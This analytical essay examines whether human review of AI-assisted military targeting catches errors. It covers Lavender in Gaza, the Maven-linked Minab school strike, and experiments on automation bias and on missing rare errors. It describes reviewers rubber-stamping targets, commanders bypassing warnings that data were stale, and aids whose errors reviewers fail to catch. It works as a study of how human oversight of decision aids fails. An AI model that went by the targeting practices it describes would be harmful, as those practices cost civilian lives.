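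Some scholars think the first reports mistook an early step for the final one. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, call the check Abraham described "a very preliminary one". The target then goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and "at times" reject it. Mimran is a former legal adviser to the IDF, so he should know how the room is meant to work. But "at times" could mean 1% of targets or 30%, and he and Dahan don't say how many of the rejected targets had come from Lavender. They also worry that officers will find it hard to avoid automation bias in intense fighting.

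Elliott doubts that the target room could have kept up. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. If a lawyer saw every file, each target would have had roughly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that not every file needs a lawyer, and he criticised Elliott for trusting unnamed sources. The tempo is also weak evidence about Lavender in particular, because those 100 hours ended before the army reportedly gave its sweeping approval, and some of the targets were probably Hamas sites known from before the war.

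The London defence think tank RUSI changed its view as more reports came out. Its early commentary on the Gospel, *Israel's Targeting AI*, argued that humans probably created the targets while the software found patterns in the intelligence. After the Lavender reports, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that those reports challenged many earlier assumptions, and added that nobody can fully judge their claims without access to the systems.

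Shereshevsky (2026) objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that scholars often assert rubber-stamping in targeting without empirical evidence. He and two colleagues ran an experiment in which people were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision aid. The gap disappeared when participants got more detail, and the researchers found no automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study. The result also may not apply to commanders in Gaza, because they could not treat a machine's findings more warily if nobody told them which findings came from a machine.

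### Was one approval in ten wrong?

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked and reviewers rejected almost none of them, the earlier bound means that about one approval in ten was wrong. Both the error rate and the rejection rate are less certain than they appear.

The sample size is the smallest problem. If "several hundred" meant 300, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true error rate at the time was probably between 7% and 13%.

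The definition of "right" matters more. Abraham writes that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, but the IDF's own standard for a lawful human target is membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities. An employee of a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without meeting that standard. One officer complained about how vague affiliation was, asking whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary counts as an operative. The 10% error rate also depends on the checkers' evidence. If they used the same phone records as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and the rate would be too low. It could also be too high if they mistook real militants with little evidence on file for errors.

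The error rate probably didn't stay constant either. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. People just below the old cut-off were less likely to be militants by Lavender's own scoring, so a sample taken before the cut-off fell is weak evidence of the error rate among them.

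The army also did not strike everyone on the list. The 37,000 were people marked at the peak, so 10% of that figure is an estimate of how many were wrongly marked, rather than wrongly killed. The error rate among those it struck could have been higher than on the list as a whole. The army looked for people at home, and officers told Abraham that a militant might sleep underground, while a civilian marked by mistake had less reason to hide. Suppose the list holds 900 militants and 100 civilians, and the army can find 30% of the militants at home but 60% of the civilians. It would strike 270 militants and 60 civilians, so 18% of its targets would be civilians, compared with 10% of the list.

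Later reviewers could push the figure the other way. If the target room caught half of the misidentified people and refused nobody else, about 5% of its approvals would be wrong. Here is how much these possibilities matter, with invented numbers for everything except the first row:

| Assumption | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The reported 10% error rate, with no refusals | 10% |
| The sample had 300 people | 7% to 13% |
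| Half the approvals come from below the old cut-off, where 30% are wrong | 20% |
| Civilians are twice as easy to find at home | 18% of those struck |
| The target room catches half the errors | 5% |

If the officers described the sample accurately, one in ten is therefore a reasonable first guess at the rate just after the sample was taken, but the sample doesn't measure the rate for the whole campaign.

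The premise that reviewers refused almost nobody also needs qualifying, because officers did call off strikes for reasons unrelated to the target's identity. B. said attacks became difficult when the army cut the number of civilians it would accept killing alongside a junior militant from 15 to five, because families were at home. Another officer said the army wouldn't strike a junior target in a high-rise because it didn't want to use an expensive bomb on him. If such reasons spared 30% of the people on a list, with militants and misidentified civilians spared in equal proportion, the override rate would be a respectable 30%, but one in ten of the remaining targets would still be the wrong person.

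The missing error rate can't be inferred from death counts. The +972 podcast mentions an Israeli intelligence database that implied 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. But officers told Abraham that they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior militant. If a strike killed the intended militant and 20 civilians, 95% of the dead would be civilians even though nobody had misidentified the target.

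The military could have learned more by investigating after each strike, as it had in earlier wars. Abraham's sources said that it skipped this step for junior targets to save time, and that they often didn't know whether the intended person had died. If so, even the IDF may have no estimate of Lavender's error rate beyond the early sample.

### What a check of sex can catch

Checking that a target is male shows when a woman has been marked by mistake, but it can't distinguish a militant from any other man.

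B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". All of them would pass a check for a male voice, as would a man who shares a militant's name or a male civil defence worker whose pattern of calls resembles a militant's. The check would stop the errors another officer mentioned, in which militants gave their phones to their wives.

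Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The reviewer rejects the 20 women and approves everyone else, so she does not check whether any man on the list was marked correctly. Her override rate is 2%, and every override is correct, but she catches only 20% of the errors. Of the 980 people she approves, 80 are still the wrong target, or about 8%.

It is also unclear whether the 10% error rate included the phone mistakes. If the people checking the sample asked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have counted a Hamas member as correctly identified even if his brother was now carrying the phone the army was tracking.

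### Why review time is weak evidence

The 20-second figure became famous because it is obviously too short. Nobody can read a surveillance file or listen to a long phone call in 20 seconds, so B. can't have been examining the evidence independently, whatever the rules required. But the figure adds little to his description of the check. Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male, and he would have approved the same people if he had spent ten minutes checking only that.

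B. probably had time to spend far longer on each target. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, though other duties may have filled the rest of his shift. By his account, officers did more checks at first and stopped once they decided the machine was usually right. Ordering reviewers to slow down would have done little good without also telling them what to look for.

Long reviews are harder still to interpret. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours could mean that analysts gave doubtful cases more attention, which would be a good sign, but it could also mean that some files were longer or some houses took longer to find. Errors in the file can mislead even a diligent analyst. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translations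 from Arabic to Hebrew. An analyst who didn't check the original audio, or didn't understand Arabic, could study a bad translation for an hour without noticing the error.

Review time also measures only one person's share of the work. A commander might reasonably approve a target in a minute if an analyst had already spent two hours on it. But a target could also go through several ten-minute reviews without any real scrutiny if each reviewer assumed that someone else had done the checking.

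The change in the corroboration rule is more informative than any of these times because it affected how much evidence a target needed. Suppose each piece of human intelligence has a 20% chance of supporting the targeting of a wrongly marked person, independently of the other pieces. Of 100 wrongly marked people, about four would pass a rule that requires two pieces, 20 would pass a rule that requires one, and all 100 would pass if soldiers skipped the step. The real percentages are unknown, and two informants who repeat the same rumour are not independent. But the military presumably has records of how many Lavender targets failed the two-piece rule before the war, and that number would be better evidence about its reviewers than the 20-second figure.

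## How did a wrong target pass human review in Iran in 2026?

Unlike the Gaza officers' general accounts of target review, reporting on the Iran war makes it possible to follow a single wrong target through the process. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

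The school that the missiles hit in Minab was once part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The Iranians fenced off the building and turned it into a school more than ten years before the strike, but the Pentagon's targeting database still listed it as part of the base. Humans made the final decision, as Admiral Cooper says they always will, but that did not prevent the mistake.

### What Maven does and who approves a target

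Maven started as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to train software to spot people and vehicles in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests over its role in targeting, and the software company Palantir took its place, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars analysis. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the ways to hit them by fuel and munitions. Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it.

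Accounts differ on how many targets the software proposes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base would have come from a list that the US has compiled over decades. If the sources are right, Maven may only have displayed the school to the people planning the strike, and a log of AI recommendations might not include the school.

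US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, maintains the target list, military lawyers scrutinise it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Human reviewers would normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional step, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is separate from the validation step in US doctrine, which checks whether the target fits the law and the commander's guidance. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

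### Did the pace of the campaign cause the mistake?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The Wall Street Journal reported over 3,000 targets hit in the first days, and the Washington Post (2026) reported 5,500 by about 11 March, or roughly 460 a day.

Reviewers could have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because planners can examine a fixed building long before the first missile flies. Ten analysts on 12-hour shifts could have spent about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in the last 48 hours before the strikes alone, which is long enough to look up a building on a public map. Nobody has published how many analysts CENTCOM had, so this estimate shows only that the number of targets didn't by itself make a check impossible.

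The school had also passed review in peacetime. U.S. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military kept revalidating it as a legitimate target even though an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. Time pressure may explain why nobody looked again in February 2026, but it can't explain the earlier reviews.

### How the school stayed on the list

That analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind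 schedule.

Another safeguard was the "no-strike" list of protected sites. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating it until Hegseth slashed the office's staff. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people already knew the list was out of date before the cuts.

A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If the Iranians built the fence more than a decade ago, even those old pictures should have shown it, so the file may have held a clue to the building's use. Albergotti's sources said that the new walls and separate entrance were visible from above, but that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared newer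 photographs with older ones.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again.

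A warning that a file is old doesn't show that the building is a school, and if most Iranian entries carried the same warning, it wouldn't have singled out Minab. But commanders should have realized from it that they needed newer information, not just a more careful reading of the file. The approval is therefore hard to excuse as an honest judgment on the evidence available. The people who developed the target may not have known that anything was wrong, but the commanders above them had a general reason to check and chose not to.

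Because of those warnings, any override rate for that day also depends on which log is used. Passing the school along unchanged counts as an approval in a log of targets but as an override in a log of database warnings, because the commander went ahead without the fresh check the software called for. A headquarters that approved every target and ignored every warning would have an override rate of 0% in the target log and 100% in the warning log.

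### Was the mistake human or artificial?

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed humans. In his account, analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. He argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The officials the New York Times interviewed in March also thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

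Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gave much the same list in September, also from Bloomberg. These later reports are better evidence than the early ones of what the investigators concluded, because they describe the inquiry's findings, but they are second-hand accounts.

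The two explanations are compatible. A person could have entered the wrong label, software could have passed it on, and officers could have trusted the result. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes roughly this sequence, in which Maven reportedly adopted the database's wrong classification. Albergotti may well be right that AI could have found the school, but someone would have had to set it to look.

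"Overreliance" is also a vague charge. It could mean that officers accepted Maven's suggestions too readily, which is automation bias. It could mean that planners expected the software to notice stale data. Or it could mean that the Pentagon let software replace the analysts who used to do the checking. Only in the first case must someone have approved a recommendation she had good reason to doubt. In the other two, she might have studied everything on her screen and still approved the school as a target.

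### Why an approval rate can't reveal a stale database

A reviewer who sees only the data that the decision aid used can catch an error if those data contradict each other or if the aid drew a bad conclusion from them. But if a false entry is consistent with everything else in the file, a wrong target looks the same to her as a right one, so even a conscientious reviewer is no more likely to catch this type of error than someone who approves every recommendation.

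Suppose she reviews 1,000 targets, and 20 have errors visible in the file, such as coordinates that don't match the photograph. She catches 18 of those and never rejects a good target. The table shows what happens as the number of stale database entries rises.

| Stale entries | Targets she refuses | Override rate | Wrong targets she approves | Share of all errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
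| 0 | 18 | 1.8% | 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8% | 12 | 60% |
| 100 | 18 | 1.8% | 102 | 15% |

Her override rate is the same in every row, although the last row has 51 times as many wrong approvals as the first. Auditors who relied on the same file would report an error rate of 2% in every row, so a re-review needs new evidence.

Figures for Maven's accuracy at recognising objects wouldn't solve this either, because an algorithm could correctly identify every building in a photograph without establishing who uses them.

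A 2019 strike in Syria shows a related problem, in which a commander has almost no evidence apart from the AI's output. According to Shabibi, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, so the ground commander could hardly compare the detection with what they had seen. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. By his account, Maven was right that there was a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

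The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it may still count the approval as correct by its own standard. A decision aid's official error rate can leave out disputed deaths as well as undiscovered ones.

### When each layer relies on another

Several layers of review should make a mistake much less likely if the reviewers catch errors independently. With four reviewers who each catch 70% of errors, for example, fewer than 1% would get past all four. Reviewers who all start from the same label are not independent, so more errors can get past all of them.

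The people reviewing an attack on a building marked "naval base" might each check something different. The lawyer checks whether the law permits an attack on a naval base. The weapons specialist checks which missile suits the structure, and someone else checks that the building isn't on the no-strike list. The commander checks whether destroying it serves her plan. They can all answer correctly and still approve an attack on a school, because none of them has checked whether the building is a naval base. Having four reviewers instead of one doesn't protect against that error.

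Reviewers may also relax because they know others are checking. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 70% of errors working alone, but only 40% when each expects the other to be careful. Together they would miss 36% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6), more than the 30% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

It isn't certain that anyone approved the Minab target because they assumed a colleague had checked it. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps", which is consistent with that explanation, but the official didn't describe anyone making that assumption. Public responses show some disagreement about who was responsible for checking. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, pointed to the thorough analysis by its assigned analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said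 there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its own intelligence.

Repeated reviews can add false confidence in the same way. If the reviewers all relied on the old label, their approvals amount to one piece of evidence. But an officer who sees that colleagues have revalidated a target several times may reasonably think it is safer than a new one.

### What the Pentagon has found out since

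The Minab error became public because the strike killed more than 150 people at a school. If an equally outdated entry led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the mistake might never be noticed. One known mistake among roughly 1,000 first-day targets therefore shows that at least about 0.1% were wrong, but it sets no useful upper limit on the error rate.

The military has a procedure that could find more of these errors. Its damage assessments have three stages, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that the military finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation by an officer outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third stage,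 and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's first source said that they could have.

That officer submitted his findings to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM then let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders who were still launching strikes couldn't use it to avoid similar mistakes. For comparison, after a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

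In June, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026), the annual defense bill included a provision to withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until lawmakers receive the unredacted investigation of the strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. According to Crust News, the Pentagon's own report was nearly finished by mid-October, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest.

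### Can civilian deaths show whether review works?

Without records of individual decisions, researchers have to rely on outcomes. In an analysis published in November 2026, Shabibi examines Somalia, where the US introduced Maven in December 2017. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased.

This is useful evidence against the claim that AI automatically makes targeting more humane. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the harm, because the number of Maven-aided strikes remains classified and outsiders can't compare them with other strikes. More strikes, looser rules or different targets could also raise the death toll. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan.

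As in Gaza, death counts are even weaker evidence about the people who approved the strikes, because a commander may examine a target closely and knowingly accept that civilians will die. A rising death toll is still a good reason to investigate the reviewers.

### What changed after Minab

A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July demanded a concrete plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon's most visible step has been an initiative for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, which The Decoder reports it unveiled after the failures at Minab came to light. Some targeting experts also hope software will automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

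That check addresses the right weakness, because a public map provides evidence that the old database didn't, and it might well have flagged the school. But CENTCOM's commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings that their data were out of date. A new alert would help only if someone had to resolve it before the target could go forward.

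## How often do people reject machine advice that is wrong?

In an experiment, researchers choose which advice will be wrong, so they can identify errors without waiting for a disaster like Minab. They can therefore measure the detection rate and the false-rejection rate separately.

In the experiment closest to a commander's work, future army officers had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education.

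### The West Point experiment

Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation and could then keep their answer or switch. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

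Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice for their main comparison, because a hidden feature in the harder ones could make the advice impossible to check. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets did not follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians but about the same algorithm aversion.

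The civilians came from an earlier and much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People switched answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 25% peak as a sign that beginners are overconfident in a technology they only partly understand.

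Horowitz and Kahn also found that when people who had done badly during practice changed their answers on an AI's advice, they moved to the right answer only about half the time if they knew little about AI, and nearly 70% of the time if they knew a lot.

### What the percentages count

The cadets' 3.9% is the 20 trials in which they switched after wrong advice, divided by all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right. Because the experiment randomised whether the advice was right, only about 258 trials can have offered wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is about 8%. The same correction raises the civilians' figure from 9% to 18%.

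Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on the wrong-advice trials, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates are about double the others because the denominator includes only wrong-advice trials, and the adjustments barely change them.

The 44.4% is more misleading. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, they "did not follow" it in 229 of those, or 89%. That seems too high to be the rate at which they rejected good advice. The count covers everyone who didn't switch, which seems to include cadets who already had the right answer.

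The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52%, hardly better than guessing. Suppose their first answers in the easier trials were equally good, and count an override whenever someone's final answer differed from the AI's:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Detection rate | 69% | 34% |
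| Trials with correct advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| False-rejection rate | 12% | 38% |

On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, while civilians rejected about 80%. The two groups would then differ greatly despite the nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, especially for the civilians. If 65% of their first answers were right, their detection rate would be 47% and their false-rejection rate 25%.

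The cadets would have agreed with wrong advice 31% of the time, far more often than one would expect from the 8% figure. In most of those cases, they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. An approval log would record all the agreements with wrong advice as missed errors, even though the AI's influence caused only about a quarter of them.

The paper also gives two sets of overall switching rates and doesn't explain why they differ. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the discussion of the results. Cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians in both sets, so the comparison holds, but neither set is a reliable measure of how often people follow AI advice.

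### What the cadets can tell us about commanders

The result is encouraging because it suggests that young officers don't simply do what a machine recommends. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Their own model gives this explanation little support. Cadets knew more about AI and scored higher in practice, but neither one predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets, or about the kind of person who becomes one, may explain the gap.

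The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%), while civilians barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and favouring a well-tested adviser would be sensible in a real headquarters. In this experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often, so the label was no guide to accuracy.

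The cadets deferred to a human analyst about as often as to an AI. By the lower set of figures, they switched 6.5% of the time for an AI and 6.1% for a human analyst, a difference small enough to be chance.

The participants were students who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The civilians took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. They all had a guide for checking the aircraft, whereas a commander may have no independent way to check a target. They also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made the advice easier to resist.

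The design can't measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. A commander whose software doesn't flag a school risks this kind of error, so the cadets' results provide little evidence about Minab.

### When the rejection is the mistake

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

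That was an override by the definition used here. Anyone who used overrides as evidence of human judgment would have to count it in the crew's favour, even though a crew that automatically followed the machine would have let the airliner pass.

The Vincennes case also shows that rejecting a machine's advice can be the more dangerous choice, though it is usually assumed to be the cautious one. Overriding a recommendation to strike usually spares somebody, at least for the moment, but overriding a reason not to fire can kill. If a log combines the two, a crew that accepts every proposed attack and ignores every reason to hold back could have an override rate that looks healthy.

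### When an aid works the same way every day

About half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. No military would knowingly use a targeting aid that inaccurate, and people may behave differently when errors are less common or more predictable.

Psychologists began testing this on cockpit automation more than 30 years ago. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick and manage fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for faults. They were supposed to notice and fix any fault the software missed. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, catching either 14 or nine of every 16 faults. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

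People whose software varied soon caught over 80% of the faults it missed, far more than people whose software was constant. The gap persisted through two hours of testing. When the software stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

In the 1992 experiment, people's performance depended on whether the software's reliability changed. Within the constant group, people with the 87.5% software did no worse than people with the 56% software, so the experiment doesn't show that more accurate software makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a review's finding that people made more errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation of varying accuracy, and they infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias. But that comparison changes both accuracy and constancy, and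 the 1992 experiment suggests that constancy mattered more, at least for aids no better than 87.5%.

Workload also affected how well people caught the software's failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This could mean that a commander who is free to concentrate on one file will not become complacent.

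Later evidence makes that conclusion doubtful. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review, found automation bias even when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem, and the machine's answer was complicated to check. Approving a target is more like diagnosis than watching a gauge, so relieving an officer of other tasks may not be enough to prevent the bias. Lyell and Coiera also warn that the studies report bias inconsistently, and that few tested whether the difference from a control group was statistically significant.

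*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people comply with automated advice, summarises earlier research in which people relied more on aids as the aids became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted. As an aid improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer can therefore miss a larger share of them while still rejecting too much of its good advice.

### When errors are rare

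Research on visual search isolates the effect of a target's rarity on how often people miss it. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in images and varied how often an image contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in searches for letters, tumours, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists and American airport screeners. These tasks are closer to reviewing a target than the cockpit experiments are. Like a target file, a screening image stays up until the expert moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older research on vigilance, which used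 signals that appeared briefly and vanished.

There is less agreement about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get into a rhythm of answering "absent" and press the button too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Requiring a second click to confirm might fix much of the problem if people were only pressing too soon, but it would do little about wandering attention.

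Whatever the cause, the obvious remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Critics of hasty targeting often propose similar measures. The only remedy that helped people find more rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, so the bursts may have made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling when one was there.

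### Why a better aid can have a worse reviewer

If reviewers behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment, improving an aid reduces the number of overrides both because the aid makes fewer errors and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

Here is what happens if wrong recommendations take the place of the targets in that experiment, for a reviewer who sees 1,000 recommendations and never rejects a good one:

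| | Aid errs 50% of the time | Aid errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 93% | 70% |
| Justified overrides | 465 | 7 |
| Missed errors | 35 | 3 |

The better aid is still well worth having, because missed errors fall from 35 to three. But they fall only about 12-fold, although the aid makes 50 times fewer errors. If a planner measured the reviewer's detection rate while errors were common and assumed it would stay at 93%, the planner would expect fewer than one missed error per 1,000 with the better aid. The actual number would be about four times as high.

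The planner would get little warning from the override rate. A reviewer who was still as good at catching errors as before would make about nine overrides, and one who had become worse at it would make seven. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, particularly since nobody would know that the batch contained exactly ten errors.

This is an extrapolation, because looking for a letter in a picture differs from looking for a flaw in a target file. A reviewer might take more care if a missed error could kill someone. The results for radiologists and airport screeners suggest that high stakes don't remove the problem. But no published experiment appears to have varied a targeting aid's error rate, say from 10% to 0.1%, and measured how many of the errors officers caught. That experiment would be more informative than another comparison of cadets and civilians.

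### Experiments with newer AI

Unlike a faulty gauge's readings, a language model's wrong answers usually come with plausible reasons. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could judge such answers when they knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In one experiment, 192 people gave probabilities for the two possible answers to difficult questions before and after talking to GPT-4, which could answer 75% of the questions correctly by itself. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. A headquarters that adopted the same procedure might catch more errors without making better decisions overall.

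In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online to check them and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling reviewers to investigate may therefore not fix rubber-stamping. A reviewer who already believes a wrong recommendation may look for reasons to approve it, and her file will then show diligent research in support of the wrong decision.

Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but they did better than either alone when people were better.

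*EduPanel* (2026), an experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, planted errors among the ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts noticed errors, but their changes did not reflect this. Given one planted error and one correct rating, they would agree less with the error 77% of the time. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

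When asked whether they agreed with the AI, the experts showed that they could to some extent tell when it was wrong, but the number of ratings they changed did not reveal this. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. In some cases, leaving a rating alone may have been the right response, since an expert who spots a bad AI rating has good reason to keep her own.

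Experts can also fail to notice errors. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes, according to a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

### What the Air Force trials leave out

The US Air Force has run experiments that could have measured detection rates among serving personnel. In its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials, military crews work on simulated battles with AI tools that propose plans. Evaluators then judge whether the plans are viable, and would only need to record which of the bad plans the crews rejected to get a detection rate.

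In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, the tools made errors that crews could catch. A general said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the machine's plans would have worked. He described one that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloudy weather.

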